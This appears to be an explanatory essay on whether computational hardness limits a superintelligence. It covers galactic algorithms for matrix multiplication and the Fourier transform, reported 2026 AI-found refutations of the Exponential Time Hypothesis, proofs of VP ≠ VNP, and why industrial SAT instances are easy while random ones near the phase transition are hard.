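Pass's algorithm starts from a way to do fewer polynomial multiplications. Suppose a program has to multiply one polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on.

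1. It forms the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. Multiplying by z moves every coefficient along by one place.
2. It multiplies each difference by A, which takes c multiplications.
3. It adds up the results, moving each one a place further along than the last. Everything in the middle cancels, leaving only A · P₁ and, far along, a copy of A · P₍c+1₎.
4. It reads off A · P₁ and uses the differences to recover the other products one at a time.

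After the third step, a gap of empty coefficients separates the two remaining products. Pass, generalizing a construction of OpenAI's, fits part of one more product into this gap. So c multiplications produce c + 2 results, though the polynomials have to be slightly longer. Applying the trick in many variables compounds the saving. This gives a method for multiplying a v × v grid of blocks with fewer than v³ multiplications, which plays the same role as Strassen's method for multiplying a 2 × 2 grid with seven.

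The exponent depends on c. Pass's formula gives about 2.69 for c = 3, 2.37 for c = 10 and 2.26 for c = 100, and approaches 2.25 only as c goes to infinity. The recipe also needs enough variables and repetitions to get close to any of these exponents, and these make the grid larger. The recursion cannot begin on a matrix smaller than the grid. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" and its constants "enormous".

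The upper bound itself seems secure, because several groups have rewritten the proof. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, prove it for every field (any number system with the usual four operations) and replace one of the original proof's main tools. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, simplifies the proof and relates it to earlier work. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gives another version and shows that no combination of that version's ingredients can give an exponent below 2.25.

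On 24 November 2026, OpenAI went further and claimed that no method can bring the exponent below 9/4. Its preprint *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which the company credits to an unnamed internal AI model, presents a lower bound that matches the upper bound. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the theorem is that any exact arithmetic circuit (a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions) for multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

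The proof is by contradiction. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, explains that it begins with a network that finds repeated entries in a list by sorting it and comparing neighbours. If the exponent of matrix multiplication were below 2.25, many such networks for separate lists could share so much work that their total work would fall below a known minimum for finding the repeats. Scott Aaronson said the value 2.25 surprised him less than the prospect of proving that the exponent is above 2 at all. The obvious minimum is 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries.

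The lower bound has much less support so far than the upper one. OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, but iXBT reports that it covers only circuits without division. That gap may not matter much, since Strassen proved in 1973 that division saves no multiplications in problems of this kind over infinite fields. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reports that independent peer review has not happened yet and that OpenAI calls the collection "raw research data". Kasanmascheff adds that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2, which is compatible with the October result but not with the November one.

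Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that by early December, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT had noticed an unannounced result in the middle of the preprint's proof. It is a lower bound of n(log n)^a logic gates, for some positive a, for deciding whether a list contains a repeated entry. For general circuits, earlier lower bounds on comparable problems had only been proportional to n. Zamir found the text long and hard to follow, and this result also awaits confirmation.

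If the lower bound is correct, it limits how much exact matrix multiplication can be improved. Unlike most hardness results, it has an explicit constant, so it applies at every size. For n = 10,000, any exact circuit needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions. The textbook method takes a trillion multiplications and Strassen's takes about 170 billion. An exact algorithm could therefore improve on the textbook method by a factor of at most 2000 and on Strassen's by at most about 340, though nobody knows whether any algorithm comes near the bound at that size. For n = 4, the formula gives 12, while a method from 1970 that works for complex numbers takes 46 multiplications.

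Neither result makes anything faster today. An algorithm with exponent 2.25 and a small constant would be very valuable, but Pass's constants are too large for this one to be practical. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported OpenAI's claim that 3-SAT is easier in the worst case than most theorists had assumed, and the same question about constants applies to that claim.

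### The Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform shows how little a further improvement in growth rate can save, even ignoring constant factors. It computes the strength of n frequencies from n samples of a signal. The direct method takes about n² steps. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n. For n = 2^30, roughly a billion samples, log₂n is 30, so the new method cut the work by a factor of about 36 million, ignoring constants. Any algorithm has to read all n samples, so a better growth rate could cut the work at that size by at most another factor of about 30.

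In September 2026, OpenAI published a construction with a slightly better growth rate. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) refines a later version of it and proves a bound of n(log n)^(1−δ), with δ = 0.0030201659. Yao and Liu checked the proof in Lean. Their model of computation assumes exact arithmetic on complex numbers and a supplied root of unity, which is a complex number that equals 1 when raised to some positive whole-number power.

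At n = 2^30, the factor (log n)^δ is about 1.01, so the improvement is about one per cent, ignoring constants. The factor would reach two only if n had about 2 × 10^99 digits. The constants are also large. The construction combines 11,640 copies of a basic unit, and each of its target computations acts on at least 21^11640 coordinate axes, a number with more than 15,000 digits. Yao and Liu note that the large number of copies affects the hidden constants.

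OpenAI made a stronger claim in November. Kasanmascheff reports that a second paper presents a faster way to compute the transform and a limit on how efficiently a circuit can do it. A hypothetical method that took n · √(log₂n) steps would save far more than the earlier one. The ordinary fast Fourier transform takes about n log₂n steps, which is √(log₂n) times as many. At a billion samples (n = 2^30), that ratio is √30, or about 5.5. The hypothetical method would therefore be about 5.5 times faster at that size if its constant were the same as the ordinary transform's, and slower if its constant were six times larger.

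A smaller constant can save more work than a better growth rate. In *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*, Alman and Rao kept the growth rate of n log n but reduced the leading constant to 3.75, compared with 5 for Cooley and Tukey's algorithm. For large n, this saves a quarter of the arithmetic operations. The improvement in the exponent of the logarithm saves only one per cent at a billion samples, even if we generously assume that its constant is no worse.

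### One growth rate, very different speeds

Two programs can also run the same algorithm at very different speeds. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Charles Leiserson and colleagues (2020) multiplied two 4096 × 4096 matrices by the textbook method on one 18-core computer. They started with a simple Python program and made it faster in six stages.

| Version | Time | Speed-up over the first version |
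|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 s (about 7 hours) | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 s | 11 |
| C | 543 s | 47 |
| C, using all cores | 70 s | 366 |
| Working on blocks that fit into fast memory | 3.8 s | 6,727 |
| Instructions that process several numbers at once | 1.1 s | 23,224 |
| Such instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 s | 62,806 |

All seven programs do about 137 billion arithmetic operations and have a running time of O(n³), so they count as equally fast in complexity theory. Using Strassen's trick at every level would reduce the number of multiplications at this size by a factor of about five, and an algorithm that took exactly n^2.25 multiplications would reduce it by a factor of 512. Even a factor of 512 is less than a hundredth of the speedup from rewriting the program.

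This is strong evidence that an agent can compute much faster than its rivals even if the growth rate stays the same. An AI could gain a great deal by rewriting slow software, without discovering any new algorithms. But the original program was unusually slow, and nobody can repeat the gain on the same program. The last version already ran at about 40 per cent of the computer's theoretical peak, so further tuning could make it at most 2.5 times faster. Engineers have already tuned the libraries that do most of the world's large matrix multiplications, so less remains to be gained there than in programs that nobody has optimized. The benefit of a speed-up also depends on how the algorithm's running time grows. Running 62,806 times faster lets an n³ algorithm handle instances about 40 times larger in the same time, but for a 2^n algorithm it adds only about 16 to n.

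## Checking whether the hardness is proved, assumed or in doubt

The estimates in the previous section used the running times of known algorithms, but a ceiling argument has to rule out every possible algorithm. Nobody has done this for most of the problems that come up in these arguments, so people rely on conjectures. In autumn 2026, a conjecture that hundreds of papers depend on probably turned out to be false.

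### Limits with a proof

Undecidability is the most firmly established kind of hardness. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. If a program H could always answer correctly, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program p, uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. D runs forever if p would stop, and stops if p would run forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer about it, so H is wrong about D. Engineers can still prove that a particular program stops, and they often do.

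The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, adds a time limit to this trick. D runs p on p's own text for at most n³ steps, where n is the length of the text, and then gives the opposite yes-or-no answer. If a program solved the same problem as D in n² steps, D could finish running it within the limit and would then give the opposite answer, which is a contradiction. (Running p inside D takes extra time, but n³ steps are enough when n is large, and adding idle instructions makes the text as long as necessary.) So some problem takes more than n² steps but not much more than n³. With an exponential limit, the same argument shows that some problems take exponential time, which proves that P is smaller than EXPTIME.

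D's problem is an artificial one about programs. To extend the result to a natural problem, someone has to show that instances of that problem can encode runs of such programs. Theorists have done this for Go on boards of every size, but not for 3-SAT, routing or scheduling. No one has ruled out an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in barely more time than it takes to read the formula.

### What the conjectures would rule out

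NP-hardness alone gives no lower bound on running time. It only compares problems with one another, and if P = NP, every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. That still allows running times such as n^(log₂n), which is not polynomial because the exponent keeps growing, but grows far more slowly than 2^n. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture in 1999, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, define it roughly as follows:

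There is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time.

The strong version concerns k-SAT, in which clauses have up to k literals. It is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in O(2^((1−ε)n)) time. If it is true, then as clauses get longer, the running time of the best possible algorithm approaches that of trying all 2^n assignments. The strong version implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP.

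The table gives four imaginary running times for 3-SAT.

| Running time | Possible if P ≠ NP? | Possible if ETH is true? | Steps at n = 100 | Steps at n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^100 | no | no | 10^200 | 10^300 |
| n^(log₂n) | yes | no | 2 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^29 |
| 2^(√n) | yes | no | 1,024 | 3.3 × 10^9 |
| 2^(0.001n) | yes | yes | about 1 | 2 |

The only running time compatible with ETH is also the shortest at these sizes. This can happen because ETH doesn't specify how large ε is, so even ETH gives no minimum time for a formula with 1000 variables. To estimate one, an argument for a ceiling also needs evidence about constants. For example, after decades of work, the best known algorithm for 3-SAT still takes about 1.307^n steps.

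What ETH implies about another problem depends on how much the reduction from 3-SAT enlarges the instance. Brunner and colleagues list many such reductions. The one to independent set produces a graph whose number of vertices is proportional to the size of the formula, so under ETH, independent set also takes exponential time in the number of vertices. For the shortest round trip through points on a plane, the reduction turns a formula of size s into about s² points, so ETH implies only that the exponent for n points grows at least as fast as √n. Ignoring constants, 2^(√n) steps for 1000 points would take about three seconds on a machine that does a billion steps a second. Both problems are NP-hard, so you can't tell from that label alone whether a computation would take seconds or 2^1000 steps.

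### How the new algorithms count solutions

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI model had refuted ETH. Its preprint, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, presents an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of k-SAT formulas for any fixed k. A few hours later, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with its model Claude named as the author. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both models found their proofs on 16 October, and that three experts spent ten days making OpenAI's version readable.

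Brunner and colleagues give the running time of both algorithms as 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))). A formula is satisfiable if the count is above zero, so counting also settles 3-SAT. The factor log log n / √(log n) tends to zero as n grows, so for any ε > 0 the algorithms are eventually faster than 2^(εn). This contradicts ETH, and also the strong version, because the bound holds for every fixed k. But the factor shrinks slowly. With natural logarithms and no hidden constant, it is 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.38 for 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

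OpenAI's preprint contains two methods. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the one in the main text using the formula (a or b) and (b or c). Each clause scores 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight assignments and adding up the products gives 5, the number of satisfying assignments. Because both clauses contain b, counting for each clause separately and multiplying the counts would give the wrong number. The method gets around this in four steps.

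1. In the second clause, replace b with (1 − T)b + Tc, where T is a number that the algorithm can choose. At T = 0, this is just b.
2. Add up the products again. When c is true, the second clause scores 1, and three settings of a and b satisfy the first clause. When c is false, the second clause scores (1 − T)b, so the two settings in which b is true contribute 1 − T each. The total is 3 + 2(1 − T), or 5 − 2T.
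3. Set T = 1. The second clause is now "c or c" and shares no variable with the first. Three settings of a and b satisfy the first clause and one setting of c satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3.
4. Find the slope of the line at T = 1, which is −2. A line with height 3 at T = 1 and slope −2 has height 5 at T = 0.

In a large formula, the algorithm chooses the replacements so that at certain values of T the variables split into groups, which it counts separately. The total is then a curve of higher degree, and to reconstruct it the algorithm needs the curve's height, its slope and the rate at which the slope changes at several values of T. Because no choice of replacements cuts every link in a hard formula, the algorithm also uses a few tallies from each group, such as how many of its variables are true, and repeats the count for every combination of tallies.

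The work therefore consists of counting within groups, running through the combinations and finding the slopes, and reducing the work in one step increases it in another. In the best balance OpenAI's preprint achieves, the number of groups grows like √(log n)/(log log n)². With natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, this is less than one group for 10^80 variables, so at that size the formula doesn't split at all. The other method, in an appendix, combines small tables of numbers along a network and has a slightly better growth rate.

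*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Claude's algorithm works. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes in which every two nodes share a string of bits. It then rewrites the count as a sum of terms, some with minus signs, each of which takes little computation when done in its own order. Next, it merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure on the smaller network. Each further level of recursion squares the number of nodes needed and multiplies the exponent by 1/√2, or about 0.71. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels, which raises K to the fourth power. A network of 10 nodes would have to grow to 10,000 to halve the exponent once, to 10^16 to halve it again, and to 10^64 to halve it a third time.

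### The sizes at which they would help

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider of TU Wien published *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), which uses the preprint's parameters to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The preprint had left this calculation out. The appendix version of the algorithm tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The main-text version does so on all inputs with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

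The number 131071 comes from a rounding step in the appendix version. In Dias and Lima's account, the algorithm takes log₂ of the total number of variables and clauses, rounds it up, divides it by 2^17 = 131,072, and rounds the result down. If that leaves zero, the recursion has nothing to work with, and the algorithm falls back on exhaustive search. Dias and Lima calculate that even above this size, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the running time that the proof guarantees stays above that of exhaustive search until the total number of variables and clauses has about a billion binary digits.

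According to a figure from Anthropic that Majdoddin relays, the bound in terms of the number of clauses, m, beats trying all assignments only when log m is above 8000. Even if the logarithm is to base 2, that is more than 10^2400 clauses. Majdoddin estimates that beating the best known algorithms takes even larger formulas, with about 2^33858 clauses when there are as many clauses as variables. Tightening the construction lowers this to about 2^420, and lowers the estimate for general 3-SAT from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). Majdoddin worked these estimates out with Anthropic's own AI models, but the running-time model also reproduces a value for Claude's algorithm that Szeider had calculated separately.

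Smaller constants would help OpenAI's algorithm a great deal. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, its bound has the form 2^(Cn/√(ln n)), which is smaller than the 2^n steps of exhaustive search once n exceeds e^(C²). With C = 3, that happens at about 8,100 variables, and with C = 10 at about 10^43. For random formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, the constant that Dias and Lima extract from the proof is about 600,000. There are also faster algorithms than exhaustive search. Compared with one that takes 1.307^n steps, the bound with C = 3 would be smaller only above roughly 10^26 variables.

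Better constants would not be enough to make Claude's algorithm usable. Majdoddin argues that, in a model that keeps only the main term of the running time, no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. A usable version would need a new idea, and nobody has ruled one out.

The fall of ETH in October 2026 removed a premise from any argument that ETH limits what a superintelligence can do. But every formula that anyone could write down is as hard to solve as before, so there is no new reason to expect a superintelligence to solve such formulas faster. The fall of ETH does weaken a common argument for hardness assumptions, that people have looked for a fast algorithm for decades without finding one. Two AI models apparently found what people had missed, and a superintelligence would presumably search even better.

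### How well confirmed the refutation is

Both companies published Lean versions of their proofs. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) compares OpenAI's Lean version with the preprint. The Lean theorem covers exact counting for formulas with a fixed clause width, using polynomial memory. Its exponent contains (log log n)² where the preprint has log log n, so the Lean theorem is slightly weaker, but it still contradicts ETH. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people have to check that the definitions of 3-SAT and running time are the usual ones. Szeider examined the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though he did not judge the proof.

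Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organize an independent review. Williams told AFP he had never fully believed ETH and felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Impagliazzo would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain the thinking behind it.

The review had not produced a public verdict in early December, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described the results as claims. Specialists treat the results differently. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) refers to "reported" algorithms, while Brunner and colleagues write that ETH is false. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), Aaronson presumes that proofs from these companies are correct unless he hears otherwise, because they come with Lean certificates.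 Two differently built algorithms, both with machine-checked proofs, make it likely that ETH is false, so a ceiling argument should no longer depend on it.

### What is left of the results based on ETH

Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that depend on ETH, according to Geekweek. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need to be re-examined, according to WIRED reporting cited in NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

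Brunner and colleagues are less worried. They propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because they divide the exponent by less than √(log n), which any fixed power of n eventually exceeds. Brunner and colleagues prove that most lower bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent. For round trips on a plane, for example, the exponent falls from √n to n^(1/2−ε).

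The Satisfiability Hypothesis could also be refuted, and that might not matter in practice either. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute it, but would still take about 2^933 steps at n = 1000. One form of the strong ETH is also still open, because the new algorithms require a limit on clause width and this form sets none.

The refutation doesn't automatically speed up every NP-complete problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that it applies to independent set, but not obviously to problems whose solution must be a connected piece of a network. The natural way to express "connected" in a formula takes about n log n variables. Replacing n with n log n in the new running time gives an exponent of about n · √(log n) · log log n, which is larger than n, so the longer formula adds more running time than the new algorithm saves.

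### VP, VNP and the status of P versus NP

Four weeks later, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that a computation is hard. Both proved that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP. They contain families of polynomials instead of yes-or-no problems, and difficulty is measured by the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the polynomials.

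The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices both are sums of many products, and the permanent has only plus signs. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that a 13 × 13 matrix has more than six billion of these products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, Gaussian elimination, which needs only about 1,500 operations at that size. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the permanent. If, for example, the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

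Anthropic's theorem is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* adds that the paper makes a similar claim, over every field, for a polynomial that describes round trips through a network. The second polynomial is useful because in fields where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

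Both proofs have Lean versions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed an external check with three independently written verification systems. But according to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by NDTV, no human mathematician has checked the proof. If it is correct, VP ≠ VNP is now a theorem rather than a conjecture.

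A proof that excludes every method based on addition and multiplication would not settle P versus NP, and Anthropic's paper does not claim that it would. An arithmetic circuit has to produce the polynomial itself, while an ordinary program only has to be right when the inputs are 0 or 1. The program can also use methods that the proof does not exclude, such as looking at single bits, comparing numbers, and using the fact that x² = x for both of those values.

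The two questions are connected in one direction. In 2000, Peter Bürgisser showed that if VP = VNP, logic circuits of polynomial size could solve every problem in NP. (Over the complex numbers, his proof assumes a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis.) So VP ≠ VNP rules out one way NP-complete problems could have been easy. In RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of Oxford says the results may bring researchers closer to resolving P versus NP, though resolving it will probably take new approaches.

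Eurasia Review noted in early December that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed P versus NP as unsolved. According to Root.cz, Aaronson wrote in a blog post of 25 November that for the first time he feels a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. He expects AI to confirm the conjecture, so to him the autumn's results make the limit set by P ≠ NP look more secure, even though one of them removed ETH.

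### How P = NP could turn out to be useless

A proof of P = NP would refute the best-known premise of ceiling arguments, but it might change little in practice. The exponent in the running time could be enormous. The blog post *Edward Witten, dinner table group think, and P=NP* (2018) gives a hypothetical running time of 720 · n^196,883, which is polynomial but comes to about 10^59,270 steps even at n = 2. The constant factor could also be too large, as it is for the galactic algorithms in the previous section.

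A proof can establish that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that if a property of networks carries over to all their minors (the networks made by deleting parts or merging linked nodes), then a network has the property exactly when it contains none of the minors on some finite list. One such property is that you can lay out the network in space without any of its loops forming a knot. Checking a network for every minor on the list takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time test exists. But the proof gives no way to find the list, and for decades mathematicians have lacked a complete one for the knot property, so they could not write the test down.

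For NP-complete problems, however, people already have an explicit algorithm, Levin's universal search. A non-constructive proof that P = NP would show that this algorithm runs in polynomial time, but not whether it is fast enough to use.

The cryptographer Nicky Mouha draws the same distinction in *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. He says that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice."

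If an algorithm for all of NP were impractical at first, researchers might be able to make it practical. They have brought the exponents of nearly all natural polynomial-time problems below 7. But those problems turned out to be fairly easy, and an algorithm for all of NP might be harder to improve.

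## Checking whether real instances are as hard as the worst case

Even if P ≠ NP, the instances that defeat fast algorithms may be rare in practice. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow writes that good tools can now often solve or approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems. He treats NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, whereas a cartoon he recalls from a 1979 textbook implied that people should give up once they had shown a problem to be NP-complete.

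Satisfiability is the best-studied example. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to compare circuit designs, look for errors in software and choose compatible versions of software packages. (SAT is the satisfiability problem with clauses of any length.)

### How a SAT solver works

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a method from the late 1990s. The solver guesses values for variables and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the reason as a new clause. Take a formula with five variables and these five clauses, all of which have to be true:

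- A: not-p or not-r or s
- B: not-r or t
- C: not-s or not-t
- D: q or r
- E: r or s

A solver might proceed as follows.

1. Guess: it sets p to true. Nothing follows from this, so it sets q to true, and then r.
2. Propagate: because r is true, B can only be true if t is true. Because p and r are both true, A can only be true if s is true.
3. Conflict: C is now false, because s and t are both true.
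4. Learn: s followed from p and r, and t followed from r. So p and r can never both be true, and the solver adds the clause "not-p or not-r".
5. Jump back: q played no part in the conflict, so the solver returns to the point just after it guessed p and drops its guesses for q and r. By the new clause, r must be false. Then q must be true because of D, s must be true because of E, and t must be false because of C. Every clause is now true.

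The learned clause rules out a quarter of all possible assignments, however many variables the formula has. Older solvers only reversed their latest guess. If a thousand unrelated guesses lay between p and r, such a solver could run into the same contradiction repeatedly, each time with different values for the unrelated variables.

When a solver reaches a contradiction that depends on no guesses, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the list of clauses the solver learned is a proof that another program can check. In the worst case, CDCL still takes exponential time. Its speed depends on heuristics for choosing the next variable, which learned clauses to keep, and when to drop all the guesses and start again.

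### Large instances with exact solutions

*On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that CDCL solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses. These formulas come mostly from testing and verifying hardware and software. The best worst-case guarantee for 3-SAT with n variables is 1.307^n steps, or about 10^1,160,000 steps at ten million variables, which is useless as an estimate of how long such a formula takes in practice.

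Routing has a similar record. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions that people have solved travelling salesman instances with up to 85,900 cities. In the largest, the cities were points on a computer chip that a laser had to visit. There are more than 10^386,000 possible round trips, and even the best algorithm with a worst-case guarantee, which takes roughly 2^n steps for n cities, would need more than 10^25,000 steps. In 2006, William Cook and colleagues finished proving that one trip was the shortest, using about 136 years of processor time spread over many machines.

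The program started from an easier problem that allows fractions of a connection, such as half of the road from one city to another. The best answer to that problem is never longer than the shortest real trip, so it gives a lower bound. The program then added constraints that real trips satisfy and the fractional answer did not. When that was not enough, it split the problem into cases. The lower bound rose until it met the length of a trip that a heuristic had already found. This worked because the bound was close to the answer from early on. On an instance where the gap stays wide, the same program has to split the problem into far more cases.

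### What structure makes a formula easy

By 2021, researchers had spent about 25 years looking for the properties that make industrial formulas easy. One candidate is a small backdoor, a set of variables whose values, once fixed, leave a formula that a fast method can settle. Trying every setting of a backdoor of k variables takes 2^k runs of the fast method, however many other variables the formula has. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman reported a backdoor of 12 variables in a logistics planning formula with almost 7,000. A solver given those 12 would need at most 4,096 runs. But it has to find them first, and Li and colleagues point out that industrial formulas can have both large and small backdoors.

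Another candidate is community structure. We can draw a formula as a graph, with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same clause. In industrial formulas, the points tend to form groups with many lines inside them and few between them. Modularity, a score for this structure, is close to 1 for industrial formulas and close to 0 for random ones. Chips and programs consist of modules, so it is not surprising that formulas about them have this structure.

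*Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports a moderate correlation between modularity and running time on industrial formulas. But modularity can't fully explain why industrial formulas are easy, because theorists have constructed formulas with high modularity whose proofs of unsatisfiability are exponentially long. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. Low treewidth does guarantee a fast solution, but many industrial formulas are easy despite having high treewidth.

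Li and colleagues tried a refinement in which communities contain smaller communities, like departments within a company. They computed properties of this structure for 10,869 formulas. Using these properties, one program identified with about 99 per cent accuracy whether a formula came from verification, cryptography, random generation or one of two other categories. A second program predicted solving times with an R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. They also generated artificial formulas, varying one property while keeping the others as constant as they could. Solving times rose with the size of the smallest communities, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation alone. Still, they knew of no property that both predicts running times for most industrial formulas and supports a proof that those formulas are easy. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) had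 already concluded that probably no single explanation is enough.

This means nobody on either side of a ceiling argument can calculate in advance whether the formulas from a new kind of task will be easy to solve. The only reliable way to find out is to generate some and run a solver on them.

### Small formulas that defeat solvers

Random formulas lack such structure. Each clause contains three variables chosen at random, each negated with probability one half. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) reports how many guesses a CDCL solver made on random 3-SAT formulas with different ratios of clauses to variables. The count was low at low ratios, rose to a sharp peak near 4.26 clauses per variable, and fell again at high ratios. Other estimates put the peak at about 4.27.

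When a formula has few clauses, so many assignments satisfy it that the solver soon finds one. When it has many, the solver runs into contradictions after a few guesses. In between, the solver often has to set a large share of the variables before it can tell that an early guess was wrong. The peak in difficulty coincides with a phase transition, where random formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. This change gets more abrupt as the number of variables grows.

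A short calculation shows that such a change has to occur. A given assignment makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, so with n variables and rn clauses, the average number of satisfying assignments is

2^n · (7/8)^(rn).

The average number of solutions equals 1 when r is about 5.19. Above that ratio, the average tends to zero as n grows, so almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. The actual transition to mostly unsatisfiable formulas happens at a lower ratio, because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average. At n = 100 and r = 4.27, the average is about 220,000, even though a large share of the formulas have no solution.

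Near the peak, a formula with several hundred variables can be too hard for a solver that easily handles an industrial formula with millions. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that for almost all random formulas with, say, six clauses per variable, every resolution proof of unsatisfiability is exponentially long. Resolution combines two clauses that contain opposite literals. For example, "not-r or t" and "not-s or not-t" together give "not-r or not-s". CDCL derives its clauses by resolution, so no heuristic for choosing variables could make a pure CDCL solver fast on these formulas.

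That theorem doesn't cover other methods, and some small formulas are much easier with another method. Suppose you have to place one rook in each of 21 columns of a board with 20 rows, with no two rooks in the same row. This becomes a formula with 420 variables and 4,221 clauses. A person can see at once that there are too few rows, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the size of the board. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) describes a solver that recognizes such formulas and counts the rows, and gives parity constraints as another example. CDCL can need exponentially long proofs for them, but Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving systems of equations, takes polynomial time.

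New ideas sometimes make even random formulas easier to solve. In 2002, Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina used methods from the physics of disordered materials to find solutions to random 3-SAT formulas with a million variables and about 4.2 clauses per variable, just below the transition. Their method cannot prove that a formula has no solution. Nobody knows a fast way to prove this for unsatisfiable random formulas above the transition, so these are better evidence for a ceiling than the rook formulas.

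The language models in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* did badly when they had to reason through random formulas themselves. Most tended to answer "satisfiable" even at ratios where almost none are, and the numbers of guesses they reported had no peak near 4.26. A model that can write and run a solver avoids this problem but still has the solver's limits.

### Average-case complexity

Average-case complexity is the study of how hard a problem is when its instances are drawn from a specified distribution, which gives the probability of each instance. The average-case difficulty depends on this choice, and the same problem can be easy under one distribution and hard under another. Theorists usually require that some fast procedure can draw instances from the distribution. Without this condition, one could put all the probability on the worst instance of each size, making the average case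 as hard as the worst case.

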